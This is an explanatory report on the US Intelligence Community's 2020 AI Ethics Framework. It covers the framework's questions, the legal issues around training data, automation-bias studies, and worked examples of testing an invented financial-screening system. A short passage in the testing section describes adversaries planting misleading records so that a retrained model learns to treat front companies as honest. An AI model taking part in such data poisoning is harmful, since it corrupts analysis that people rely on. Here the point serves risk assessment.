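# The US Intelligence Community's AI Ethics Framework and Its Questions for Practitioners

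## What the framework is and how it was meant to be used

On 23 July 2020, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published two short documents about artificial intelligence in intelligence work. The *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* ("the principles") is a page of general commitments. The *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* ("the framework") is six pages long and consists mostly of questions for intelligence personnel who build, buy, use or manage AI.

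The Intelligence Community (IC) is the group of US agencies and departmental offices that do intelligence work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), it has 18 members, known as IC elements. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) are independent, and the other 16 belong to six government departments, including nine in the Department of Defense. ODNI's *How the IC Works* lists members ranging from the National Security Agency to small offices in the Treasury and the Drug Enforcement Administration. Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004 to advise the president and to get these organisations to work together. The Director does not run them all, and each has its own mission and legal powers, so ODNI was writing the framework for readers as different as satellite operators and FBI staff.

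The framework may now appear under a different name. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order covers websites and policy documents. Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. By 21 November, ODNI's index page, *SI Ethics*, listed a "Super Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community".

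### The release in July 2020

Work on the framework began well before its release. In March 2020 Ben Huebner, who headed ODNI's civil liberties, privacy and transparency office, told an industry event that the IC had been working on it "for quite a bit of time", according to C4ISRNET's *The intelligence community is developing its own AI ethics* (2020). The Pentagon had adopted its own five AI principles the month before. Federal News Network quoted Huebner as saying of the IC's principles, "None of them will be surprises."

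John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, approved both documents. Breaking Defense's *Intelligence Agencies Release AI Ethics Principles* (2020) dated his approval to the month before the release, which fits the framework's label, "Version 1.0, June 2020". ODNI named no individual authors. In its press release, *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020), it credited data scientists, privacy and civil liberties officers and "other key stakeholders". Huebner added attorneys to that list when speaking to reporters, according to FedScoop's *ODNI issues guiding principles for ethical artificial intelligence*.

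Officials gave several reasons for the exercise. ODNI's *Ethical AI, Essential for the IC* gives the simplest one, that data was growing exponentially and the number of analysts was not. Dean Souleles, ODNI's chief technology adviser, accepted that AI was the way to cope but said it needed its own guidance. According to FedScoop, he told reporters that older software gives a fixed output for a given input, while AI systems produce probabilistic results. The IC still has to be able to explain to the president why it reached a conclusion and how it might be wrong, he said. Huebner likewise said that when a cabinet member asks an intelligence briefer "How do we know that?", the briefer cannot reply that the algorithm said so.

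ODNI also wanted the framework to show the public what intelligence agencies consider when they decide whether to use AI, and it invited comments. Much of the agencies' AI use is classified, so Huebner could offer to discuss it only "in general terms".

### From six principles to 57 bullet points

In the principles, the IC makes six commitments: to use AI lawfully and with integrity, to be open about that use and answer for it, to guard against bias, to keep people at the centre of how it develops and uses AI, to make its systems secure and resilient, and to draw on outside science and technology. These are norms for applying existing law. ODNI wrote that they "do not modify or supersede applicable laws, executive orders, or policies".

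Huebner said that the framework put "meat on the bones" of the principles. Its introduction restates their commitments as ten aims, each completing the phrase "AI should", and ten groups of questions follow in the same order. For example, the principle on bias is a promise to "take affirmative steps to identify and mitigate bias". The matching aim is narrower, to mitigate *undesired* bias as far as practicable without spoiling the system's usefulness. The questions for project teams are about whether the data are complete and represent the setting in which the system will work.

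| Group of questions | Bullets | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: goals and risks | 6 | 16 |
| Legal obligations and policy | 5 | 7 |
| Human judgment and accountability | 7 | 13 |
| Undesired bias and objectivity | 6 | 16 |
| Testing | 6 | 10 |
| Builds, versions and evolutions | 5 | 10 |
| Documentation | 7 | 9 |
| Transparency: explainability and interpretability | 5 | 9 |
| Periodic review | 6 | 8 |
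| Stewardship and accountability | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **57** | **103** |

Answering the framework's questions takes more work than the count of 57 bullets suggests, because 26 of them contain more than one question, and one bullet on bias contains six. *Intelligence Applies Ethics to Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the defence trade association AFCEA, identified bias as the area of greatest focus. That is true of the explanatory text, but the purpose group has as many questions as the bias group.

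The framework covers the principles unevenly. Accountability appears in at least four groups of questions. Security has no group of its own and gets only a few questions, mostly under testing. The sixth principle, which commits the IC to engage with outside scientists, is barely covered. The closest match is a bullet about "user and peer engagement" in periodic review, which seems to refer to colleagues.

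### Terms that ODNI left undefined

ODNI wrote for specialists and used several technical terms without explaining them. Some of these are measures of performance, which are easiest to tell apart with an example. Suppose a system searches 1,000 documents, of which 50 are relevant. It flags 80 documents, and 40 of them are relevant.

- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly relevant: 40 of 80, or 50%.
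- *Recall* is the share of relevant items that the system flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of irrelevant items that the system wrongly flags: 40 of 950, or about 4%.

Half of the documents this system flags are flagged by mistake, even though its false-positive rate looks small. Its overall accuracy, the share of all documents it sorts correctly, is 95%, but a system that flagged nothing would also score 95%. This is a good reason to choose a measure that suits the task, as ODNI asks teams to do.

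*Drift* is change over time in the data or conditions a system encounters, which can lower its accuracy even if the software stays the same. *US person information* is information about US citizens, permanent residents and certain US organisations, which intelligence agencies may handle only under special rules. *ICD 203* is the Intelligence Community directive that sets standards of objectivity and sourcing for analysis. It predates the framework and binds analysts whether or not they use AI.

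ODNI defined *undesired bias* as bias that could undermine analysis, harm individuals or affect civil liberties. Intelligence agencies deliberately build some other bias into their systems because they want software that focuses on foreign targets and minimises the collection of US person information.

### How a team was meant to use it

ODNI wanted technologists, mission staff, risk managers, lawyers, privacy and civil liberties officers, and the people who read the finished intelligence to work through the questions together, each contributing what they know. It also told agencies to make sure everyone involved has enough training to answer them.

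Huebner gave Federal News Network an example of why the mix matters. A voice-to-text system trained mostly on one region's dialect will be much less accurate on another dialect of the same language. The developer can find out which dialects the training recordings covered, but the analyst who reads the transcript can't know this unless someone tells them. Whether the agency may keep the recordings is probably a question for the lawyer.

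A team's effort should vary with the stakes. ODNI wrote that teams should test a system "at a level commensurate with foreseeable risks", and that the assessed risk determines where and how far a human takes part. It had in mind uses ranging from "basic business tasks" to "highly sensitive intelligence analysis". Some of the concepts may not apply to a given system, so a team decides early on which questions matter for it. The team also has to follow its own agency's procedures, which the framework supplements.

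Using the framework should produce a written record. ODNI described the guide as a "reasoned approach to judgment" and as help with documenting what a team considered. One group of questions is devoted to documentation, and most of the other groups also include requests to write things down.

The framework has no scores or pass marks, and ODNI requires no particular answer to any question. Nobody has to sign off on the answers or report them to ODNI. One of the testing questions concerns the minimum information "you must have to approve an AI for use", so ODNI evidently assumed that somebody approves systems, but it left the agencies to decide who does so and how.

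The few firmer sentences are all outside the bullet points. The introduction opens by saying that the use of AI "must match" the IC's missions, authorities and responsibilities. The testing group begins by saying that every system "must be tested for accuracy" before deployment, in an environment that controls for known and reasonably foreseeable risks. It also "must be clear" before deployment who will maintain, monitor, update and eventually retire the system. But ODNI set no consequence for skipping the accuracy test and no numerical threshold for passing it, so a team could meet the requirement with a test that showed poor accuracy.

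### Why ODNI chose questions over rules

"The framework isn't a checklist," Huebner told reporters on the day of the release, according to C4ISRNET. "It certainly doesn't answer every question." (The description suits some parts better than others. Six of the seven documentation bullets start with "Have you documented", and a reader could tick them off quite comfortably.)

The officials gave two reasons for this design. "It is too early to define a long list of do's and don'ts," Federal News Network quoted Souleles as saying, because the technology was moving fast and the agencies were still learning how it worked. Huebner's reason was that the Pentagon had written its document for one department, while ODNI's had to apply equally to 17 agencies (the count in 2020, before the Space Force joined) with different authorities and missions. Souleles's argument implies that ODNI should write rules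 later, but it has published no revised version since 2020. Huebner's argument still applies because the agencies are as varied as they were then.

Both officials presented the questions as a starting point. Huebner said that use cases would follow, showing how different agencies apply the framework in different parts of their work. Souleles told Breaking Defense that working groups were developing "many different standards and procedures for practitioners". Readers in 2020 could not yet see this material. ODNI's principles came with only the six-page framework, whereas the Pentagon's had come with an 80-page supporting annex.

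Nothing in the framework would stop a team from answering its questions badly and still proceeding. The team might write down that nobody knows how often the system wrongly flags people, that no one has checked the training data, and that the project will go ahead anyway. EPIC, a privacy research and advocacy group in Washington, wrote in comments to the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that safeguards for AI should be in place before use and "effectively enforced". The framework goes some way towards putting safeguards in place before use, but it relies on other people to enforce them.

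When reporters asked how ODNI would verify that agencies followed the framework, Huebner pointed to the documentation, which agency lawyers, inspectors general (internal watchdogs who audit an agency and report to its head and to Congress) and privacy officers could read. An inspector's job is much easier if a team has recorded its reasons, even bad ones, and the law applies whether or not it has. But this check works only if the team writes an honest record and somebody with the power to intervene reads it, and the framework guarantees neither.

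The argument from variety is a good argument against common thresholds, but a much weaker one against common procedure. The tolerable error rate for software that picks out people can't be inferred from the rate for software that counts aircraft on a runway, Souleles's example of a task that AI does well. But ODNI could have required a named official in every agency to sign the answers, or asked each agency for a yearly list of the systems it had reviewed, without deciding what any of the answers should be. It wrote "must" about testing and responsibility, where one rule could hold for everybody, and a signature seems no harder to standardise than those.

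## Deciding whether to use AI and who answers for it

ODNI begins by asking a project team what it wants to achieve and whether it needs AI to do so. The team has to find out whether AI is likely to work, whether another method would carry less risk, who would benefit and who might be harmed. A good answer describes the task without mentioning AI ("find the payments that belong to this smuggling network") and compares at least two ways of doing it. If a team instead makes the product its goal, such as "to deploy a machine-learning capability", nobody can later tell whether the project succeeded, because simply buying the software would meet that goal.

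ODNI also asks how false positives and false negatives would affect the mission and the people under analysis. Teams can easily misjudge these effects if they think in percentages, so it helps to count the misclassified records.

### A worked example

This case and its numbers are invented. An intelligence agency holds 1,000,000 records of payments and shipments, in several languages. One hundred of them involve a network that buys missile parts through front companies. A vendor offers an AI system with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The system would find 90 of the 100 relevant records and miss 10. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 irrelevant records, or 9,999.

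| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Irrelevant | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| **Total** | **10,089** | **989,911** | **1,000,000** |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, a precision of about 0.9%. The vendor could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of 99%. Precision is so low because the *base rate*, the share of records that are relevant, is so low. If 10,000 of the million records were relevant, the same system would find 9,000 of them and wrongly flag 9,900 others, so nearly half its flags would be right. With only 100 relevant records, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the flags to be right.

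Reviewers who check 500 flags a day need about 20 days to get through them all, and they find four or five relevant records a day. Without the system, reading all million records would take them 2,000 days. Whether that saves enough time depends on the mission. If the parts ship next week, 20 days is too long, unless the system can rank its flags so that reviewers see the ones most likely to be relevant first. If another million records arrive every month, the reviewers will have time for little else.

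The team also needs to compare the system with a method that doesn't use AI. Suppose analysts search the records for the names and addresses of known front companies. They find 60 relevant records and wrongly flag 400, which reviewers can clear in a day. The AI system finds 30 more relevant records but wrongly flags 9,599 more, or about 320 for each extra find. Using it is probably worthwhile if a wrong flag only takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but it is a terrible choice if a flag alone can freeze somebody's bank account or put their name on another agency's list.

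A good answer to the question about purpose would therefore include these counts as well as the 99%, and explain what happens to a person between the flag and the review. It would also describe who is likely to be among the 9,999, such as honest traders who use the same freight agent as a front company. The errors may affect some groups more than others, which the team can only find out by testing.

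### Tracing the authority for the data

The legal questions start with where the data came from. ODNI asks the team to identify the authority, agreement or contract behind every source of training, testing and operational data, and someone who can explain its limits. In the invented case, the training records might come from an old investigation, the test records from an allied government, and the million operational records from a commercial data broker. The agency may hold all of them lawfully and still have no right to use them together. The ally may have shared its records for counter-terrorism only, and the broker's contract may forbid passing on the results.

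ODNI's example of a limit on reuse is the Privacy Act, a 1974 law on federal records about individuals. Agencies should use data covered by the act for a purpose compatible with the one for which they collected it. If the training set included employees' security vetting files, a lawyer would have to decide whether using them to train software to spot front companies is compatible with vetting staff. A good answer lists each dataset with its source, authority, limits and deletion date, and the official who confirmed them. "We obtained all data lawfully" is a poor answer because it doesn't address reuse.

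ODNI also asks whether anyone proposes later uses of the AI for which the law prohibits using the underlying data. Colleagues who work on tax fraud or immigration might want to use a system that finds front companies without knowing the terms on which the ally shared its records. The team can't foresee every later use, but it can write down those it already knows are off limits.

Combining data creates further legal, records-management and classification risks, according to ODNI. Two unclassified lists can reveal a secret target, or a lot about people's private lives, once somebody joins them. Just Security, a law and policy website, cites a 2021 press report that the Defense Intelligence Agency receives commercial location data from smartphones, including phones in the United States. The website's later article, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, adds that foreign intelligence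 programmes collect vast volumes of Americans' communications without a warrant. An AI system with access to both could match people's movements to their messages much faster than an analyst could. Permission to hold each dataset doesn't settle whether an agency may combine them into a profile.

### Bought models and the 2024 interim guidance

These questions become much harder to answer if the agency buys a *foundation model*, a system trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. The vendor usually doesn't share the training data, so the team can't trace the authority for it, even though it may well include information about Americans.

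Government lawyers addressed the problem in a four-page document, *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), a copy of which is in the policy archive AGORA. The White House at first withheld the guidance, then released it after questions from the New York Times, as Savage reported in *Spy agency memo sets rules for artificial intelligence, Americans’ private data* (2024).

Under Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, each agency may handle US person information only under guidelines approved by the Attorney General. Once an agency has "collected" information, limits apply to how it keeps, searches and shares it. If buying a model counted as collecting its training data, the agency might have to apply those limits to much of the internet. Joshua Geltzer, then the top legal adviser to the National Security Council, told Savage that the lawyers feared this would severely inhibit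 experiments.

They decided that acquiring a model does not generally count as collecting its training data, but it may if the agency can access the data in its original form and has the authorisation and intent to do so. If an agency *fine-tunes* a model (trains it further) on US person information that it has collected, or connects the model to such information, it has to follow its guidelines on use, querying, retention and sharing. If a model's answer to a prompt contains information that the agency doesn't already hold, and an analyst copies, saves or uses it, the agency has presumptively collected it.

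A team that buys a model should still review the training data "to the extent reasonable and practicable", and its analysts need to know that pasting an American's name from a chatbot's answer into a report may count as collection. The lawyers were less strict about record-keeping, telling agencies only to "explore" ways of marking US person information that a model returns and to "consider" what documentation is appropriate for prompts designed to return it.

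Feldman, in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), argued that the rule on fine-tuning makes no sense for this technology. The Attorney General's guidelines assume files that somebody can find, share and delete, but fine-tuning changes a model's *weights*, the numbers that shape its output, without storing a copy of the documents. The Defense Department's guidelines let an agency keep unevaluated US person information for at most five years. If one training document reaches its deletion date, the agency may have to discard the whole model, because nobody has a reliable way to remove one document's influence without retraining the model. Under the sharing rules, a user might need clearance for millions of training documents to use a model that never reproduces any of them. The querying rules assume that users look up stored records, but a prompt makes the model generate new text.

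Feldman expects cautious agency lawyers to respond by avoiding fine-tuning. They would choose commercial models they can't inspect, or connect a model to a separate database, where the old rules on access and deletion still work.

Feldman is right that deletion is a hard case, but the conclusion that agencies "will be unable to train or fine-tune models internally" goes too far, because the rule applies only to fine-tuning on covered information. Feldman's own example, Defense Llama, is a Meta model that the company Scale AI fine-tuned on military doctrine, humanitarian law and intelligence guides, which presumably contain little covered information. A team could also remove US person information from its training set, or plan to retrain before the oldest records expire. And models do sometimes memorise and repeat passages, as Feldman accepts, so a deletion rule that didn't cover models would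 leave a gap. Feldman proposes exempting models if their developers can show, through adversarial testing and output filters, that the models don't disclose such information. That seems reasonable if the tests are good enough, though Feldman concedes that none of the safeguards is perfect.

It is unclear whether the interim guidance still stands. The lawyers were supposed to review it every six months, but according to Feldman no revision has appeared in public. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. The White House also rescinded "associated guidance" without naming the documents. The interim guidance could easily be one of them, since its review schedule ran from Biden's memorandum and it relies heavily on the White House's 2024 companion framework.

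In July 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community's AI ethics page still listed the interim guidance, but the page may have been out of date, because it also listed the companion framework, the most obvious candidate for "associated guidance". Executive Order 12333, the Attorney General's guidelines and the Privacy Act apply either way. A team that wants to rely on the 2024 reading of "collection" should get its general counsel's view in writing. This is fairly urgent, because the new memorandum orders agencies to start exchanging AI models, and the 2024 lawyers expressly left open whether agencies may share models trained on collected intelligence.

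### Where a person has to decide

ODNI asks at what points, "if any", the process needs a human, so it accepts that some uses need none. For systems that could help deprive people of constitutional rights or interfere with their civil liberties, it asks how the team will ensure that an individual human is involved and accountable. It suggests two points for human involvement, before the results are used in analysis and before they are passed on for further use.

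The screening system needs both checks. A reviewer should read each flagged record before an analyst relies on it, and somebody more senior should decide whether a name leaves the agency. Reviewers' time limits what the first check can achieve. If five reviewers share the 500 daily flags, each has less than five minutes per flag in an eight-hour day, which is enough to compare names and addresses but hardly enough to investigate a company. At half an hour per flag, the pile would take about 126 working days, or roughly six months.

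Reviewing flags also doesn't catch the 10 relevant records that the system missed, which are among the 989,911 that nobody reads. If the reviewers spent another ten days reading 5,000 of those at random, they would have about a 5% chance of finding even one. "A human reviews all outputs" is a poor answer here because it omits how long the human has and what the human never sees.

The *accountable human* is the named person who answers for the system or for a decision made with its help. ODNI asks whether this person knows about the designation, which is a sensible question in a large organisation. It also asks what qualifications the role requires and what the person must know to judge the AI's reliability. For the screening system, that would include the one-in-112 precision, the missed records, the data behind those figures and the languages in which the system does badly, because knowing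 only that the software is "99% accurate" isn't enough to do the job.

A good answer is a named person and a deputy who have both agreed in writing to be accountable. "The analytics team" and "the vendor" are poor answers. ODNI also asks how accountability passes to another person, since people change posts while systems stay in use. The outgoing official should hand over the known faults, open complaints and access rights, and the successor should accept the role on a stated date. Without that date, each may believe the other was in charge when something went wrong.

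### Biases that the reviewer brings

ODNI also asks how introducing an accountable human may "produce cognitive biases and/or confirmation bias". The human is there to catch the machine's mistakes, but bias can make them miss some. A reviewer who already suspects a company will readily believe a flag against it because of *confirmation bias*, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already thinks. A reviewer with no opinion may show *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. The opposite is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject good advice because a machine gave it.

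Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested these tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Each participant did five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had had "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

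People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more trusting than none, and agencies could consider this when designing one-hour training courses. Switching is only a rough measure of bias, though, because people are right to switch when their first answer was wrong and the advice is good.

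*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a newer experiment that gave the same task to people closer to the job, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Among trials where the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

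Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases after advice from a well-tested adviser and in 4.6% after advice from one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. This partly supports ODNI's idea that reviewers should know how reliable a system is. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better results, but they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, although the gap in automation bias remained after adjusting for practice scores.

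Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure may be too high, because they counted people as following advice only if they switched answers. Their 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in 44% of them), so they may have counted some cadets whose first answer already agreed with the AI as rejecting its advice.

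An agency can't learn from an aircraft quiz how often its own reviewers will accept a wrong flag, but in the invented case even a low rate matters. If reviewers accept just 1% of the 9,999 wrong flags, about 100 irrelevant records go forward, more than the 90 relevant ones. Reviewers may also get so used to wrong flags that they dismiss a right one. A good answer to ODNI's question would be to have reviewers write down their own view before they see the system's score, and to mix in some records with known answers so the agency can measure how often reviewers go along with a mistake.

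Sometimes the fault lies with the procedure rather than the individual. Horowitz and Kahn point to two Patriot missile accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The automated identification failed, and established practice was to default to the automated settings. Better reviewers would not help much if they are instructed to trust the machine.

### Who can limit or stop the system

The stewardship questions concern responsibility over the system's whole life. ODNI asks who will maintain the AI, who is "ultimately responsible" for its decisions, and who is accountable for the ethical considerations at every stage. It doesn't say whether one person may hold all these roles. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, a directive from January 2025, also provides for an IC-wide chief AI officer to whom IC elements can turn. But an official at that level is unlikely to notice when one screening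 system starts flagging the wrong people.

The most useful of these questions is who will receive a concern that the AI no longer meets the framework, and whether that person has authority to "modify, limit, or stop" it. If the answer is no, the person can receive complaints but cannot change or stop the system in response. It is also a bad sign if complaints go to the manager who bought the system, who may not want to hear that it was a mistake. A good answer names somebody who can suspend the system the same day and sets out in advance what would justify this, such as a rise in wrong flags or a legal objection to some of the data.

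The team should also plan what analysts will do while the system is off. In the invented case, they could go back to searching for known front companies. That search finds 60 of the 100 relevant records, and reviewing the results takes a day. This works only if somebody has kept the list of companies up to date.

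## Testing, documenting and reviewing the system

An official can answer for the screening system only if the team knows how it fails and whom those failures harm. The team can learn little about either from the vendor's figures, because they are averages from a test someone else ran.

### Bias that the agency doesn't want

ODNI asks teams to find and reduce only "undesired" bias because intelligence agencies bias some systems on purpose. This system, for instance, is set to skip records that concern only Americans.

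The term "undesired bias" does not specify who must find the bias undesirable. Suppose the agency selects records in one language because the network's members speak it. The filter also selects the records of every honest trader who writes in that language. ODNI's definition covers harm to those traders whatever the agency intended, so the team should count it as undesired bias. ODNI's later directive, ICD 505, uses the term "unintended bias" instead, which fits this case less well because the filter is deliberate.

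ODNI lists five points at which bias can enter, and the screening system could be biased at all of them. In data collection, the old investigation behind the training records may have covered only two ports. In feature extraction, which turns raw records into the variables a model uses, software that converts names into Latin letters may give several surnames the same spelling. In labelling, investigators may have marked only the cases they could prove, leaving undetected front companies labelled as honest in the training data. The chosen model may process some languages more accurately than others. Reviewers who trained on cases from one country may come to expect guilt in other cases from that country.

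An overall error rate can hide all of this. The vendor's 1% false-positive rate could be the average of 0.7% on 900,000 records in the main languages and 3.7% on 100,000 records in a less common one. The system would then wrongly flag about 6,300 records from the large group and 3,700 from the small one, so a tenth of the records would produce about 37% of the false alarms. An honest trader in the small group would be about five times as likely to come under suspicion as one in the large group. Flags in the small group would also be right less often: if relevant records are equally common in both groups and recall is the same, one flag in 79 would be right in the large group and one in 412 in the small one.

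The team could require a higher score before the system flags a record in the less common language. Say this cuts the group's false-positive rate to 0.7%, but also cuts its recall from 90% to 70%. Reviewers would have 3,000 fewer wrong flags to clear, which saves six days, and honest traders in both groups would face the same risk. The agency would also miss two more relevant records. (Overall accuracy would rise from 99.0% to 99.3%, another reason not to judge the system by accuracy.)

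ODNI asks how far a team can reduce undesired bias "while maintaining sufficient accuracy" and leaves the team to decide what is sufficient. Missing two shipments of missile parts to reduce bias may well be unacceptable. But the team should first find out whether reducing bias requires missing them, since more training records in the less common language might improve both rates. If the gap remains, reviewers need to know about it. Dean Souleles of ODNI said analysts have to understand the biases in their data, which he called "not substantially different from core mission of intelligence", according to C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020).

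### What a test can prove

ODNI asks the team to choose a measure of performance and the level it requires. It is best to do this before the test, because people who have seen the results will be tempted to find them good enough. In the invented case, the required level depends on how much time the reviewers have. If the parts ship in ten days, reviewers can clear 5,000 flags before then, so the false-positive rate has to be below about 0.5%, half the rate the vendor offers.

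Suppose the team tests recall on 100 records that it knows to be relevant, and the system finds 90. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or about six percentage points, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. To narrow the margin to two points, the team would need about 865 relevant records, which it may not have. The uncertainty is greater for small groups. If ten of the test records are in the less common language and the system finds nine, its true recall for that language could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

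Small samples also make the false-positive rate uncertain. If the system wrongly flags ten of 1,000 irrelevant records, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could be anything from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and review could take anywhere from 10 to 37 days. Irrelevant records are easy to find, so the team has little reason to use a small sample here. It should also compare the worse end of the range, not the measured rate, with the level it requires.

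These margins are valid only if the test records resemble the operational ones. If the test records came from an ally's investigation in another region, a larger sample of them won't correct for the difference.

The network will also try to avoid detection. It might split its payments, switch freight agents, or plant misleading records in the data broker's files so that a retrained system learns to treat its companies as honest. ODNI asks whether the team has considered how to make the system more robust to attack, and whether anyone has tested each layer of the software for security threats. The US signals intelligence agency, NSA (2025), released guidance on AI data security with the FBI and allied agencies. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the three main risks in the guidance are weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift. An easy first test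 of the screening system is to have colleagues alter some known relevant records as a smuggler would and count how many the system still finds.

The invented case shows why ODNI's question about feedback loops matters. Suppose reviewers accept every correct flag and 1% of the incorrect ones, and the agency then retrains the system on the accepted records. In the less common language, these would be 9 relevant records and 37 irrelevant ones, so 80% of the new examples of guilt would be wrong. In the main languages the share would be 44%, which is still high. The new version would probably flag an even larger number of honest traders in the small group, and reviewers would then "confirm" some of those flags as well.

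A vendor may refuse to explain its method because it is proprietary. ODNI asks what limitations follow from that, what risks the vendor's assumptions and motives add, and what minimum information the agency needs to approve the system. The team can do without the source code more easily than without a fair test. It should insist on:

- running the system on its own records, which the vendor hasn't seen
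- error counts by language
- an account of where the training data came from
- notice of every update
- enough detail to explain a flag.

The agency should put these demands in the contract, because it loses most of its leverage once it signs. Congress seems to have had the same idea, since a statute on AI in the intelligence agencies (as published by CustomsMobile) calls for policies on setting performance objectives for purchased systems and enforcing them by contract. If a vendor won't allow the test, the agency should buy a different system.

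### Answering "How do you know this?"

A system can find the right records for the wrong reasons. For example, if every front company in the training data used the same bank, the system might learn to flag that bank's customers. It would do well on test records from the same investigation, then fail when the network changed banks. ODNI warns that AI can achieve the expected outcome "despite using inappropriate criteria" and asks what level of explanation the purpose requires. For the screening system, a list of the factors that raised each record's score might be enough for a reviewer to notice that the system was relying on the bank.

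ODNI also asks how the team would answer an intelligence consumer, such as an official reading the finished report, who asks "How do you know this?" In *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019), Blasch, Sung and colleagues proposed holding machine output to the standards ICD 203 sets for human analysts. They suggested a standard sentence giving the probability of a result, its sources and the system's confidence in it. They also wanted users to see which data most influenced the result and which alternatives the system evaluated.

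Their scale of probability terms starts with "remote", for chances of 1% to 5%. A flag from the screening system is right about 0.9% of the time, so the probability based on a flag alone is below the scale's lowest range.

An analyst could honestly tell the official that software flagged the payment from a million records, and that about one in 112 such flags is correct. The analyst could add that a colleague then matched the buyer's address to a known front company, using shipping papers that were not among the software's records. Almost all the confidence comes from those papers. ODNI asks how the team independently verified its results, and a reviewer who only rereads the flagged record has not verified them independently.

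ICD 505 now generally requires AI output to be marked as such, and the team also has to decide how to do this. The marks matter most once a flag has left the team, because another analyst may find the same company in two reports and take them for independent sources when both go back to one flag. Readers should also know that software may repeat one mistake on thousands of similar records, unlike a tired reviewer, whose mistakes are scattered.

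### Recording versions and unsuitable uses

Six months after the system flags a company, an inspector may ask why the agency suspected it. By then the team may have retrained the system twice, and the current version may not flag the company. ODNI asks whether an auditor could tell which version was in use at any moment and which data each version used. The team therefore needs to store the date, version, score and threshold with every flag, and the training data and test results with every version.

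If an ally withdraws its data, or some of it turns out to be forged, the agency can also use these records to find the versions trained on that data and the reports that relied on those versions.

ODNI wants teams to document which uses they did and did not design a system for. Along with the legal limits on reuse, a team might record that it never tested the system on tax fraud and that the system performs poorly in one language.

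ODNI asks how to make such documentation available to all potential consumers, but a list of weaknesses would help the network avoid detection. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, suggest that commercial developers leave security vulnerabilities out of public documents but show them to auditors. An agency could do something similar by attaching a short label to each flag and keeping the full record for people with clearance. Blasch and colleagues proposed such a label, modelled on food labels.

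### Setting the terms of a review

Test results go out of date as trade routes shift and companies change their names. If the screening system's false-positive rate doubles to 2%, the number of flags rises from 10,089 to 20,088, and reviewing them takes about 40 days instead of 20. Because a million new records arrive every month, the backlog would keep growing.

They would at least notice that, but they probably wouldn't notice a fall in recall, because so few of the records are relevant. If the system started finding only 60 of the 100 relevant records instead of 90, the number of flags would drop only from 10,089 to 10,059. To catch this, the team has to mix in records it knows are relevant and count how many the system finds. With 100 of these, a fall from 90% to 60% would be obvious, but a fall to 85% could be chance.

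ODNI asks the team to decide how often to check the system, how much drift to accept and who is responsible for checking. For the screening system, the team might count flags every week, run the known records every month and repeat the full test after every update. It might accept up to 12,500 flags per million records, which would take 25 days to review, and suspend the system above that. The checker should be a named person who didn't build the system and has time set aside for the job.

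These intervals are guesses. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops held by the US standards institute NIST. It lists how often to run checks among the open questions, and detecting drift among the remaining challenges.

ODNI also asks how the accountable human will respond if an adversary or ordinary changes in the environment affect the system's accuracy. The team needs to know the cause because retraining on recent records is a common remedy for ordinary drift, but if an adversary has planted misleading records, retraining would train the system on them.

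### General-purpose models from a vendor

The questions suit a system built for one task and trained on a known set of records. Today a team might instead give each record to a vendor's large language model and ask whether the record looks like the network's work. The team could then answer only part of what ODNI asks.

| Subject | What the agency can find out | What depends on the vendor |
|---|---|---|
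| Bias | Error rates by language on its own records | What the training data contain and omit |
| Testing | Precision and recall for its own task | Whether published test scores are trustworthy |
| Transparency | Which records it gave the model | How the vendor trained the model to respond |
| Versions | Which named version it used | What changed between versions |
| Review | Whether its own results have shifted | When the next update arrives |

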